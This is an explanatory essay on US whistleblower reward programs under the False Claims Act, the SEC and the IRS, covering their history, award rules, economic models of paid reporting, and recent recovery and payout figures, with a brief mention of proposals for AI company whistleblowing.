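# Whistleblower rewards and qui tam suits: evidence from three US programs and the case for AI companies

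## How the three programs pay for information

A whistleblower reward is money that a government pays to someone who reports a violation of the law, usually as a share of whatever the report helps it collect. Three US federal programs offer such rewards on a large scale. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has cheated the government, in the government's name, and keep part of what the suit brings in. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays for tips about securities fraud, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) pays for tips about unpaid tax. The SEC lists a single award of $279 million, from May 2023. The three programs have run for years, and their records also offer evidence on the newer question of whether people inside AI companies should be offered similar rewards.

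A private suit under the False Claims Act is called a *qui tam* suit, from a Latin phrase that Doyle's *Qui Tam* (2021) translates as "he who prosecutes for himself as well as for the King". The person who brings the suit is the relator. The SEC and the IRS run reward programs, in which the agency enforces the law and pays the informant a percentage (the award share) of the money it collects.

### Why governments buy information

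Insiders can often easily spot fraud against a government that outsiders can barely detect. Someone in a hospital's billing office may know exactly what is going on, while Medicare, the US health insurance program for older and disabled people, relies mostly on the bill and the hospital's own paperwork. Patients can't help much, since few of them know which treatments they needed. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, adds that closer oversight costs money and can distort the services being inspected, and that officials have little incentive to pursue waste because the loss isn't theirs.

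Tax evasion hides in much the same way. According to *IRS Highlights Partnership With UK's New Whistleblower Program* (2026), the agency sees webs of offshore accounts and shell companies, spread over several countries, that outside investigators struggle to trace. The people who can explain them are accountants, bankers and executives. (The UK tax authority started its own scheme for large cases in November 2025, with IRS help.)

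An insider who knows all this still has good reasons to keep quiet. When Congress rewrote the False Claims Act in 1986, a House report noted that an employee may be the only person able to expose a fraud, but may be unwilling to lose a job over it. A reward offsets some of that risk. The government also doesn't have to guess in advance what a tip is worth, because it pays the reward as a share of money it has already collected.

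### The False Claims Act

Paying informers is an old idea, and for much of its history it was unpopular. The earliest example Doyle cites is from 695, when King Wihtred of Kent promised half the fine to anyone who informed on a freeman for working on the Sabbath. English statutes of the fourteenth to sixteenth centuries often paid informers, and some people made a profession of finding forgotten laws and threatening to sue people under them unless they settled. The jurist Edward Coke classed these informers among the "viperous vermin", and Elizabeth I had to issue a proclamation to protect them from mobs.

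The American law dates from March 1863, during the Civil War. It made the fraudster pay the government $2,000 plus double its loss, and it gave the relator half. Senator Howard, the sponsor, said openly that he wanted to tempt one conspirator to betray the others, which he called "setting a rogue to catch a rogue". In 1942 Attorney General Francis Biddle complained that relators were copying their allegations from the government's own indictments, and he asked Congress to repeal the law. The following year Congress kept the law but barred suits that rested on information the government already had. It also gave the Justice Department 60 days to take over a case and cut the relator's share to at most 25%, or 10% if the department took over.

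In 1986 Congress reversed course, in large part because of fraud in military purchasing. According to a Senate report, 45 of the 100 largest defense contractors had been under investigation in 1985. The amendments raised damages to three times the loss, raised the whistleblower's maximum share to 30%, and let employees sue over retaliation.

A relator today must have a lawyer to sue. The relator files a complaint in federal court under seal, so the defendant does not hear of it, and gives the Justice Department a written disclosure of substantially all the evidence. The department must then investigate. It can issue subpoenas and compel testimony, and it often works with the FBI or with the inspector general of the agency that lost the money. The law gives it 60 days, but according to the department's memorandum *False Claims Act Cases*, government lawyers usually ask the judge for six more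 months at a time. In the district that the memorandum describes, most cases that end in intervention or settlement stay sealed for at least two years.

The department then decides whether to intervene, which means taking over the suit and having primary responsibility for running it. If it declines, the relator may continue alone, in the government's name but at the relator's expense. The department can also settle early or ask the court to dismiss the case. According to the memorandum, it intervenes in fewer than 25% of suits.

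A defendant who loses owes triple damages plus a penalty for each false claim, although Leder-Luis notes that few cases reach trial and that clear-cut ones settle. Under the U.S. Code, the relator gets 15–25% of the proceeds if the department intervened and 25–30% if it declined, and the defendant also pays the relator's reasonable legal fees. The higher share seems to compensate for extra work and risk, since a relator who goes on alone needs a lawyer willing to fund the case, often in return for a share of any award. If the relator pursues a declined case and loses, and the court finds the claim "clearly frivolous" or brought mainly to harass, it can order the relator to pay the defendant's legal fees.

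The constitutionality of these private suits is still disputed. In September 2026 a federal appeals court vacated a ruling against them (Littler, *Don't Close the Compliance Manual Yet*, 2026), but it left other constitutional objections undecided (Law360, *11th Circ. FCA Qui Tam Revival Queues Up Next Challenges*).

### The SEC program

Congress created the SEC program in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, the financial reform law that followed the 2008 crisis. A person, alone or jointly with others, sends the Commission a tip, and the Commission decides what to do with it. The program does not let informants bring a fraud suit themselves.

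If the Commission brings an action and obtains an order for more than $1 million in monetary sanctions (penalties, repayment of unlawful profits, and interest), it posts a public notice. The informant then has 90 calendar days to apply for an award. The tip does not count as an application, so even an informant whose information was decisive has to watch for the notice and apply. Staff make a preliminary determination on the award, and the Commission issues the final order.

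Under the U.S. Code, a whistleblower's award is 10–30% of the money the SEC has collected, while the $1 million threshold is based on the amount it has ordered. In September 2025, the SEC recognized a whistleblower who had explained complicated transactions, identified key witnesses and saved the staff significant time, but it paid no award because it had not collected any money, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

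The Commission has discretion within the 10–30% range. It raises the percentage for significant information, continuing help to investigators, and use of the company's internal reporting channels. It lowers the percentage for unreasonable delay, involvement in the fraud, and interference with internal reporting. Since December 2020, it has presumed the full 30% when none of those negative factors applies and it expects the maximum award to be no more than $5 million. At 30%, that covers collections of up to about $16.7 million. The Commission can still award less, for instance if the informant gave only limited help. In cases outside the presumption, it may not reduce the percentage merely because the dollar amount is large.

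The Commission pays awards from an Investor Protection Fund, which it fills with sanctions it does not distribute to victims. An award therefore does not normally reduce what defrauded investors get back.

### The IRS program

The False Claims Act does not apply to claims, records or statements made under the tax code (Virginia Employment Commission, *The Federal False Claims Act*), so rewards for reporting tax fraud need a separate law. The IRS had discretion to pay informants long before 2006. The Tax Relief and Health Care Act of December 2006 made payment mandatory in large cases and set up a Whistleblower Office to administer the awards.

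According to the IRS's *Submit a whistleblower claim for award*, an informant applies by sending Form 211 to the IRS Whistleblower Office. The informant must sign under penalty of perjury to qualify for a mandatory award. The office analyzes claims and passes credible ones to IRS examiners or criminal investigators. If the IRS acts on the information and collects money, the U.S. Code requires an award of 15–30% of the proceeds, provided that more than $2 million is in dispute. If the taxpayer is an individual, their gross income must also have exceeded $200,000 in at least one of the tax years at issue. Since 2018, "proceeds" has included criminal fines and civil forfeitures as well as tax, penalties and interest.

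Below those thresholds, the older discretionary power still applies, with no guaranteed minimum. Discretionary awards came to a smaller share of the money collected in fiscal 2024, at 17.4% compared with 26.3% for mandatory awards, according to the IRS's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2025).

The IRS generally pays a whistleblower several years after the claim, because it pays only from money it has collected and only once the taxpayer has run out of appeals and can no longer claim a refund. The wait is longer if the taxpayer litigates, the audit spreads to other years or related companies, or a second whistleblower contests the split. To shorten the wait, the IRS now pays for the finished parts of a claim before the rest is done, and over 89% of its award money in fiscal 2024 went out this way. An automatic federal budget cut also reduces every award, by 5.7% that year.

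### Original information and guilty informants

The SEC program pays only for "original information". The information must come from the informant's independent knowledge or analysis, the Commission must not already have it from someone else, and it must not derive solely from a hearing, a government report or the news media. There are exceptions where the informant was the original source. Because analysis counts, an outsider who works out a fraud without having seen it can qualify. The informant must also come forward voluntarily, meaning before the SEC or certain other authorities ask about the subject.

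The False Claims Act has a similar rule, which the courts apply. A judge must dismiss a suit that substantially repeats allegations already public through federal proceedings, federal reports or the press, unless the government opposes dismissal or the relator is an "original source". An original source is someone who told the government before the allegations became public, or who has independent knowledge that materially adds to them and gave it to the government before suing. Once one relator has sued, nobody except the government can bring a related suit on the same facts. The IRS rule is less strict, because an informant whose claim rests principally on public sources can still get an award of up to 10%. That cap does not apply if the informant originally provided the information that led to the IRS action.

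Whistleblowers who took part in the wrongdoing can still collect a reward, within limits. A court may reduce the share of a relator who "planned and initiated" the fraud by as much as it thinks appropriate, and the IRS may do the same to a tax informant. That phrase does not cover minor participants. The SEC applies a broader standard and lowers awards for people who took part in the misconduct or profited from it, as it did four times in fiscal 2025. None of the three programs pays an informant convicted of a crime connected with the case.

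### Anonymity and retaliation protection

The SEC program offers the most secrecy of the three. An informant can submit a tip and claim an award anonymously through a lawyer, but must give the Commission their name before being paid. Commission staff may not release anything that could reasonably reveal the informant's identity, unless a public proceeding requires them to disclose it to the defendant.

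Apart from the seal, little protects a relator's identity. When the Justice Department intervenes, it asks the court to unseal the complaint, and the relator must then serve it on the defendant. The relator's name ordinarily becomes part of the case's title, as in *United States ex rel. Marcus v. Hess*, a 1943 Supreme Court case. IRS claimants must sign their claims, so the agency knows who they are, but tax secrecy law keeps it from publishing data that would identify them. Some court cases over tax awards have titles that withhold the claimant's name, such as *Whistleblower 972-17W v. Commissioner*.

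Each of these laws also gives employees a legal remedy for retaliation, whether or not they receive a reward. The core remedies under each law are reinstatement with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and legal costs. The laws differ in details that can decide whether a particular employee has a case.

- **False Claims Act.** Contractors and agents have protection along with employees, and it extends to efforts to stop a fraud even if nobody files a suit. The deadline is three years.
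- **SEC.** The statute defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the Commission, so a person who has told only a manager may fall outside it. The basic deadline is six years from the retaliation.
- **IRS.** Protection dates only from 2019. It does cover reports to a supervisor, and an employer cannot make staff sign it away or take the dispute to arbitration. But the employee has just 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and can go to court only if the department has not ruled within a further 180 days.

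The IRS reports that confidentiality rules limit what it can share with the Labor Department, which handles retaliation complaints from tax whistleblowers.

### The same $10 million in each program

Suppose an insider who took no part in a fraud reports it, and the government wins. In the False Claims Act case, a contractor has overbilled the government by $10 million, and the court awards full triple damages. In the SEC case, the Commission orders and collects $10 million in sanctions. In the IRS case, the agency collects $10 million from a corporation. Leaving aside the penalties for each false claim, the informants would receive the following amounts.

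| | False Claims Act | SEC | IRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money the share applies to | $30 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Informant's payment | $4.5–7.5 million with intervention; $7.5–9 million without | $1–3 million, with $3 million presumed | $1.5–3 million before the budget cut |
| Who sets the amount | Federal court | The Commission | Whistleblower Office |
| Route for challenging it | Ordinary appeal | Federal appeals court, but not over an amount within 10–30% | Tax Court |
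| When the money comes | After judgment or settlement, often with two years or more under seal first | After the notice, the 90-day claim window, the Commission's order and collection | After the taxpayer's appeal and refund rights end, generally several years |

The relator's advantage comes mostly from the tripling of damages. Tripling also lets the government recover more than it lost, even after paying the relator. With intervention and a 25% share, it keeps $22.5 million against a loss of $10 million. Real cases tend to pay less because they settle. If this contractor settled for double the loss, the relator would get $3–5 million with intervention and $5–6 million without. A 5.7% cut reduces the IRS informant's award from $1.5–3 million to roughly $1.4–2.8 million.

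The programs differ more when the fraud is smaller. If the fraud is $600,000, triple damages come to $1.8 million, and the relator gets at least $270,000. The SEC informant gets nothing, because the sanctions fall below the $1 million threshold. The IRS informant gets whatever the agency decides to pay.

### When the agency does nothing

All of that assumes the government acts on the information. But officials might read it and do nothing, perhaps because they doubt it or have too few investigators.

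An SEC informant gets no award if the Commission takes no enforcement action. The statute lets informants appeal the Commission's award decisions within 30 days, but it does not let them bring the fraud case themselves or force the Commission to bring it. Tax informants are in much the same position, because the IRS has to pay them only if it "proceeds" with an action.

If the government declines a case, a relator with a willing lawyer can still pursue it, for a larger share. But the government can have the suit dismissed over the relator's objection, after giving the relator a chance at a hearing, and can settle over that objection if the court finds the terms fair. It can also rejoin a declined case later for good cause. According to the Department of Justice memorandum, relators usually drop the suit when the department tells them it intends to decline. Even so, Leder-Luis argues that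 private enforcement generates substantially more litigation than the government conducts alone, since the department has limited resources and relators have a profit motive. Whistleblowers who report securities or tax fraud depend on the agency to take the case, however strong their evidence.

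## What economic models predict about paid reports

In 1974, twelve years before Congress strengthened the False Claims Act, the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler suggested turning law enforcement into a market. Private enforcers would earn money by catching offenders, which would align their interests with those of the people the law protects. William Landes and Richard Posner formalized the idea in 1975, and A. Mitchell Polinsky compared private and public enforcement of fines in 1980. Most of this early work was about whether private firms could replace public enforcers.

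Later economists asked when a government that still enforces the law itself should pay for information. This narrower question fits the SEC and IRS programs better. *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati 2016) compares paying informants with hiring investigators. Investigators use up resources to rediscover what a lawbreaker's employees, neighbors or relatives almost always know, while a reward only moves money from one person to another. In Givati's model, rewards therefore work better than investigators as long as the risk of false reports is small.

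### When a report pays

Leder-Luis models the choice facing a relator and a lawyer, who have to agree before either can sue. They file when

π × s × R > Cw

R is the money the government would recover, s is the award share, π is the chance of winning, and Cw is the relator's private cost, including the lawyer's time and whatever the relator loses by accusing an employer, such as a job or a career.

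In Leder-Luis's data on healthcare suits, about 35.7% of suits recovered money, and relators received $4.23 billion of the $26.47 billion total, or 16%. Multiplying these rates gives an average value to the relator and lawyer of about 5.7 cents for every dollar they hope to recover. That is about $86,000 for the median settlement of $1.5 million and $1.3 million for the mean settlement of $22.7 million.

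Now suppose the private cost is $300,000. The pair would break even on a recovery of about $5.3 million and ignore anything smaller. Very strong evidence that raised the chance of winning to 80% would lower the break-even point to $2.3 million. Raising the award share to 30%, with average evidence, would lower it to $2.8 million.

The chance of winning and the award share enter the formula in the same way, so an agency that doubled the odds of acting on a good tip would encourage insiders as much as one that doubled the reward. The formula also assumes that people don't mind risk and would value a 10% chance of $1 million the same as a certain $100,000. That may be roughly true of a law firm with many cases, but it is surely less true of an employee with one career, so the real threshold for reporting is probably higher.

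### Too few suits, and too many

The relator and lawyer compare their own payment with their own costs. Leder-Luis sets beside this the comparison that a planner concerned with everyone would make. The suit is worth bringing when

β × [π(1 − s)R + πDs + Dg] + Hb > Cw + Cd + Cp + Hc

The bracket contains the government's expected share of the recovery, plus the value of specific deterrence (Ds) and general deterrence (Dg). The weight β lets the planner value a dollar of public money at more than a dollar. Hb and Hc are the benefits and harms to patients' health if a lawsuit changes how doctors treat them. The costs are what the defendant spends (Cd) and what the courts and government lawyers spend (Cp).

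Two hypothetical frauds show how much the comparisons can differ. In both, the relator and lawyer would spend $300,000 on the case, the defendant $200,000 and the government $100,000. The defendant would settle for double the loss, and both examples use the average chance of winning and award share given above. The small fraud would continue for another ten years if nobody sued, and the large one has already stopped.

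| | Small, continuing fraud | Large, finished fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Loss so far | $200,000 | $5 million |
| Possible recovery | $400,000 | $10 million |
| Expected payment to relator and lawyer | $23,000 | $571,000 |
| Their cost | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Do they sue? | No | Yes |
| Expected future fraud prevented | $714,000 | None |
| Cost to everyone | $600,000 | $600,000 |

Awards depend on past losses, so a relator earns nothing for the future losses that a suit prevents. A relator may therefore not sue over a small fraud, even when the expected future savings alone would cover everyone's costs. The difference between the relator's reward and the public savings could be large, since Leder-Luis's estimates for Medicare put the savings from specific deterrence at several times the settlements.

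The suit over the large fraud is harder to judge. It costs $600,000 and prevents no further fraud of that kind. It still easily passes under Leder-Luis's formula, because the government expects to keep about $3 million. But the defendant loses what the government gains, and Leder-Luis calls such suits potentially inefficient for that reason. If the recovery is treated as only a transfer, the suit has to be justified by its general deterrence, which is very hard to measure.

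Leder-Luis and Malani (2025), in *The Economics of Healthcare Fraud*, distinguish frauds that waste resources from frauds that only move money. A hospital that treats simple pneumonia but bills for severe pneumonia takes money from Medicare, but the patient gets the right care. A doctor who orders needless genetic tests takes Medicare's money and also wastes laboratory time. Preventing a dollar of either fraud saves Medicare the same amount, but society gains more from preventing the needless tests.

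Leder-Luis suggests that the government could pay relators a share of the money their suits save by deterring future fraud. That would reward people for stopping small frauds early, but someone would have to estimate how much fraud each suit prevented, and relators would wait even longer for their money.

### How large the reward should be

To deter a violation, the government has to make the expected sanction larger than the gain. Suppose an employer could make $2 million by breaking the law and would pay $10 million if an employee reported it. The violation loses money on average if the chance of a report is more than 20%. If the sanction were $4 million, the chance would have to be more than 50%.

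The reward sets the chance of a report, because an employee reports when the reward exceeds the personal cost of reporting. If employees' costs are spread evenly between zero and $1 million, 20% of them will report for a reward of $200,000 and half will report for $500,000. *Of Snitches and Riches* (Givati, 2017) concludes that the reward should rise with the ratio of the wrongdoer's gain to the sanction. Less serious violations often carry lower sanctions, so they may need larger rewards than serious ones.

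The three US programs pay a percentage of the money collected, so awards rise with the amount collected, while the award needed in this example falls. A 10% award would pay $1 million where $200,000 would be enough, and $400,000 where deterrence requires $500,000. Givati also points out that the IRS and SEC rules for setting awards leave out the factors that matter in the model: the wrongdoer's gain, the whistleblower's personal cost and the likelihood that a report succeeds.

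The reward must also be larger when a whistleblower has more to lose by reporting. In Givati's example, a young employee at a start-up, with decades of future jobs at stake, may need a larger reward than a car worker close to retirement. But once the personal loss becomes very high, the best reward in the 2016 model drops to zero, because persuading someone to report would do more harm than the violation. This result treats the loss as fixed. Better protection against retaliation would reduce it, and might make a reward worth offering again.

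Rewards may also affect who gets hired. *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire* (De Mot and Mungan, 2024) models an employer who has a chance to break the law and may turn away a productive worker who might report it. If the employer intends to break the law, a worker who would add $1 million in profit isn't worth hiring when the employer expects the hire to lead to $2 million in sanctions. The best reward in this model balances deterrence against lost hiring, so it rises with the harm the violation does and falls as the sanction rises. In Givati's model, the best reward doesn't depend on the harm, because the government can see the wrongdoer's gain and set the reward accordingly.

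De Mot and Mungan acknowledge that they have little direct evidence of such hiring decisions, which employers would have good reason to hide. They also assume that nobody makes false reports, so a firm with no opportunity to cheat would have no reason to avoid hiring potential whistleblowers.

### False reports and the accuracy of courts

A fine deters a firm only if obeying the law protects the firm from it. Suppose the fine is $10 million, and courts acquit 20% of guilty firms and convict 10% of innocent ones. If employees report only guilty firms, a firm that breaks the law faces an expected fine of $8 million, and one that obeys it faces none. If employees report every firm, guilty or not, an honest firm faces an expected fine of $1 million. Breaking the law then costs only $7 million more than obeying it, so a firm that could gain $7.5 million by cheating will do so.

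Givati finds that a larger reward may be the right response to the risk of false reports. It attracts more false reports but proportionally more true ones, so the gap between guilty and honest firms widens again. But when false reports become likely enough, the reward needed for deterrence would attract so many of them that the best reward is zero.

*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi and colleagues, 2017) adds a penalty for lying, which Givati's model lacks. An employee who reports receives the reward if the court convicts the firm and pays the penalty if it acquits. With the error rates above and a reward of $3 million, a false report has a 10% chance of winning the reward and a 90% chance of incurring the penalty, so lying is profitable on average unless the penalty is at least about $333,000. A true report wins 80% of the time, so it remains worthwhile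 until the penalty reaches $12 million.

Between those two figures, employees report guilty firms but not honest ones. Few employees could pay a fine of $333,000, so Buccirossi and colleagues argue that large rewards need criminal penalties for fabricated reports.

The range shrinks as courts become less accurate. If courts decided wrongly 40% of the time in both kinds of case, the penalty would have to lie between $2 million and $4.5 million. A stricter standard of proof protects innocent firms but makes true reports more likely to fail. If the standard is too strict, nobody reports and every firm cheats. Improving the courts' accuracy is the only change in the model that always helps. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that reward programs are a poor fit for countries with weak courts.

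Because employees who report risk retaliation, the reward has to be at least some minimum amount. In the model, a reward equal to the penalty plus twice the harm from retaliation is always enough to separate true reports from false ones. If the penalty is $1 million and retaliation would cost the employee $500,000, that reward is $2 million.

This version of the model is harsh on honest employees, who pay the penalty whenever the court wrongly acquits the firm. Real programs don't punish people just because a case fails. Buccirossi and colleagues therefore add a second trial, and the employee pays only if a court finds the report was fabricated. The balance between reward and penalty still matters, but honest employees face less risk.

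Both models also assume that the employee knows whether the firm broke the law. They describe liars well but leave out honest employees who misread an invoice or report a vague suspicion. Heavier penalties for perjury would do little to prevent those reports, and an agency may have to read many of them.

### Paying for silence

A guilty firm can also pay the employee not to report. With the same $10 million fine, a $3 million reward and an 80% chance of conviction, reporting is worth an expected $2.4 million to the employee, ignoring any penalty if the case fails. A report would cost the firm an expected $8 million. Some secret payment between those amounts would leave both better off, unless the employee would want more than $5.6 million extra for the trouble and risk of the deal.

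Buccirossi and colleagues find that when a firm can easily pay an employee to stay silent, the reward may have to exceed the fine to prevent the deal. None of the three programs can offer that much, because they pay a share of what the government collects. A reward larger than the fine would also let a firm and its employee profit by staging a violation, paying the fine and sharing the rest of the reward.

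Real firms have a harder time buying silence, because several people usually know about the fraud. If four employees each wanted the $2.4 million that a report is worth, the firm would have to pay $9.6 million, more than the expected fine. Rewards work less well against fraud that only one or two employees can see, because buying their silence costs less.

Buccirossi and colleagues oppose any rule that makes employees report to their company first, because a warning gives guilty managers time to buy the employee's silence. Iwasaki (2018), in *Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting*, sees more value in internal reports because they can stop a crime before it does much harm. They disagree largely because Iwasaki assumes an incorruptible compliance department, while Buccirossi and colleagues assume that top management is behind the crime.

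In Iwasaki's model, small rewards don't increase internal reporting. The firm knows that the employee won't go to the authorities, so it ignores complaints. A moderate reward makes the threat of going to the authorities credible, and the firm becomes more likely to back down when its compliance department steps in. More employees then speak up internally, because they can prevent harm they would feel bad about. As rewards become very large, employees stay quiet inside the company because stopping the crime would cost them the payment, and internal reporting eventually falls to zero.

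Iwasaki cites SEC figures showing that about 83% of award recipients who were current or former employees had raised the matter internally or knew their supervisors were aware of it. This suggests that existing rewards weren't high enough to make internal reporting collapse, at least among people who won awards.

### Why motives matter

In Iwasaki's model, guilt about the harm can lead an employee to report internally without any reward. Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, leave out rewards and compare three motives: clearing one's conscience, improving social welfare and imposing costs on the employer. They find that the motive affects how readily a regulator should pursue tips and how severely it should punish the firms it catches. In general, the best policy doesn't use the harshest possible penalties or pursue every complaint, even if pursuing complaints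 costs nothing.

An employee who cares about the public may keep quiet about a minor lapse if the penalty would close the factory, while an employee with a grudge would see that penalty as a reason to report. A regulator that pursued every complaint would help the second employee hurt the company.

Most known whistleblowers seem to have had at least some moral motive. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found one in at least 87% of their cases and a financial motive in 27%, although rewards were rarely available. They drew the cases from lists of famous whistleblowers whose reports had succeeded, so the sample provides little evidence about people who kept quiet. Those people matter most for a reward program, which has to persuade people who would otherwise say nothing. A reward could also weaken moral motives, an effect called crowding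 out that none of these models includes.

### Predictions to test

- More people should report when the award share rises, when the agency acts on more good tips, or when retaliation protection improves.
- Paid reports should concentrate on large frauds with strong evidence, while small, continuing frauds go unreported.
- If rewards grow while penalties for lying and the accuracy of courts stay the same, fabricated reports should eventually become more common.
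- Internal reporting should increase as rewards go from small to moderate, then fall if they become very large.
- Rewards should reduce violations most where the sanction is large compared with the gain, where innocent firms rarely lose, and where several employees know what is going on.

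## Official accounts of money recovered and paid out

Yearly totals can't settle most of these predictions, but they do show how much money moves through the three programs. The False Claims Act is by far the largest. From October 1986 to September 2025, settlements and judgments in qui tam suits came to $61.0 billion, and relators received just under $10 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics*. The IRS (2026) puts its own program at more than $8 billion recovered and more than $1.4 billion paid out since 2007. The SEC awarded nearly $1.1 billion in the four fiscal years from 2023 to 2026. (A federal fiscal year ends on September 30.)

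| | Qui tam suits, fiscal 2025 | SEC, fiscal 2025 | IRS, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money recovered | $5.34 billion in settlements and judgments | Not reported; awards imply $200–600 million collected | $474.7 million collected |
| Awards | $330 million | Over $60 million | $123.5 million |
| Award share | 6.2% | 10–30% by law; average not reported | 26.0% |
| Number of awards | Not reported | 48 | 105 |
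| Cost of running the program | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported (84 staff) |
| Longer-run totals | $10.0 billion on $61.0 billion since 1986 | Awards of about $1.07 billion in 2023–2026 | Over $1.4 billion on over $8 billion since 2007 |

The SEC's recoveries are estimated from its awards, which are 10–30% of the money collected. The number of awards only roughly matches the number of people who received them, because the SEC counts each person who shares an award separately and counts a person twice if they win two.

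### What counts as money recovered

The Justice Department counts a settlement or judgment in full, even if the defendant has paid nothing yet. The IRS counts money only when it pays the informant, which can be years after the taxpayer paid. Its total at the end of fiscal 2024 left out the hundreds of millions of dollars it had already collected on unfinished claims.

If a contractor agreed in September 2025 to pay the government $10 million over five years, the department's total for 2025 would include the full $10 million. If a company finished paying $10 million in back taxes that same month, the IRS figures would include the money only when the informant got an award, perhaps in 2028.

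The SEC reports awards in the year it grants them but often pays them later. It paid whistleblowers $170.2 million in fiscal 2025, almost three times what it awarded that year. Of this, $110.3 million was for awards from earlier years, according to Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026), a law firm's account that draws on the SEC's financial report.

The Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* gives a total of more than $85 billion since 1986. This is the figure officials quote most often for the False Claims Act, and it is larger than the one in the table because it includes cases the government started itself. Qui tam suits account for 71% of the total, though this share is probably a little high, because until October 2019 the department's statistics left out non-qui tam cases that local US attorneys handled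 on their own.

### The False Claims Act's record year

Fiscal 2025 had the law's largest annual total, $6.89 billion, though not all of it has necessarily been collected. Qui tam suits accounted for $5.34 billion, with $3.05 billion from suits in which the department intervened or otherwise took part and $2.29 billion from suits it declined. That $2.29 billion is 29% of the total from declined suits since 1986.

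The government may never collect much of this money. Relators in declined suits received $44 million in 2025, or 1.9% of what defendants owed on paper, compared with 23.7% from 1987 to 2024. The law entitles these relators to 25–30% of what the government collects. If they received that share in 2025, their payments came from only $148–177 million in collections.

The same calculation for intervened suits, where the legal range is 15–25%, gives collections of $1.1–1.9 billion out of $3.05 billion. Altogether, relators seem to have been paid on between a quarter and two-fifths of the year's qui tam total. This is a rough estimate. Some settlements cover claims the relator didn't raise, and the department may not have agreed on every relator's share by the end of the year.

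Appeals explain a large part of the gap. According to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*, the total includes judgments on which the government has not yet recovered anything, such as a $1.6 billion verdict against the drug company Janssen. Without Janssen, the year's total would be about $5.3 billion, behind 2014 ($6.16 billion) and 2021 ($5.71 billion). These figures are not adjusted for inflation, and adjusting them would favor the earlier years further.

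The Janssen case and a $948.8 million judgment against the pharmacy company Omnicare together make up 37% of the 2025 total. One or two cases can affect the totals for other years almost as much. The total fell from $5.71 billion in 2021 to $2.26 billion in 2022 because recoveries in cases without a relator fell from $4.02 billion to $250 million. Qui tam recoveries rose over the same period, from $1.69 billion to $2.01 billion.

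Declined suits produced $1.2 billion in 2022, more than intervened suits did, and relators received 29% of it. That share is close to the legal maximum, which suggests that the defendants had paid.

Relators also filed a record 1,297 new suits in 2025, up from 712 two years earlier. Most cases take years, so these suits contributed little to that year's recoveries, and their value won't appear in the accounts for some time. Health care accounted for 84% of the qui tam money recovered in 2025 but only 458 of the new suits. Suits involving neither health care nor defense rose from 324 in 2023 to 798 in 2025, which was about four-fifths of the growth in filings.

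### Why SEC awards fell in 2025

The SEC awarded about $600 million in fiscal 2023, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. The total fell to $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025, the lowest since 2017. The SEC gives no reason for the fall in its 2025 report.

The program's Investor Protection Fund held $318.5 million at the end of the year, after making all its payments, so the program was not short of money. In 2025, 48 people won awards, compared with the 47 reported for the year before in the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), but the average award fell from about $5.4 million to $1.25 million.

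Some whistleblower lawyers suspect that the Commission has become less generous. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) describes it as "more stingy". The 2025 figures support this a little, because the Commission reduced eight awards for late reporting, up from three the year before. But lower percentages can't explain the whole fall in total awards. If every award had dropped from the legal maximum of 30% to the minimum of 10%, the total would have fallen by two-thirds, but it fell by 76%. The cases behind the awards must therefore have brought in less money. Even at 30%, the 2024 awards required at least $850 million in collections, while the 2025 awards, even at 10%, came from at most $600 million.

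The smaller cases could be due to chance. The record $279 million award made up nearly half of the 2023 total, so a year without a similar award will look low by comparison. But awards in 2023 would have been around $320 million even without it, so that one case doesn't account for the decline over three years.

Delay is another possible explanation. Outten & Golden point out that the SEC lost 17% of its staff in 2025 and changed its enforcement priorities under a new administration. At the end of that year the Commission still expected to pay between $218 million and $654 million in "probable" awards, which is 10% to 30% of about $2.2 billion, so decisions on a good deal of money were pending. Staff had also recommended awards in 82 preliminary determinations. A staff shortage would normally reduce the number of awards as well as their size, and the number didn't fall, but staff may have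 finished the simpler, smaller claims first.

The awards that followed fit the delay explanation reasonably well. Smoak reports that the SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million in fiscal 2026. In the first three months of that year, it denied every claim it decided (Whistleblower Network News, *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*). In April it awarded one person more than $50 million for early information about a company that had misled investors (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip*, 2026). The other 64 awards averaged about $1.7 million, so most awards remained small.

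Awards look unlikely to return to 2023 levels soon, whatever happens to the backlog. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026 and won orders for about $1.1 billion, a continued decline according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Even if a whistleblower had helped in every case, and the SEC collected every dollar and paid the maximum, awards would total about $330 million. The real figure will be much lower, although the SEC can also pay awards on related cases that other authorities bring.

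### The IRS pays a few large awards

The tax program's payouts are even more clearly concentrated in a few large awards. In fiscal 2024 the IRS made 21 mandatory awards, averaging $5.7 million, and 84 discretionary awards, averaging about $36,000. The mandatory awards made up more than 97% of the money awarded.

The number of awards the IRS makes in a year is a poor guide to how much it pays. In 2016 it made 418 awards worth $61.4 million, and in 2018 it made 217 worth $312.2 million, its highest annual total. The $123.5 million it paid in 2024 was its third-highest total, though it made fewer awards than in 2023.

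The IRS paid whistleblowers 26.0% of collections in 2024, compared with an average of 17.7% since 2007. The higher share might seem like a rising cost to taxpayers but a fairer deal to informants.

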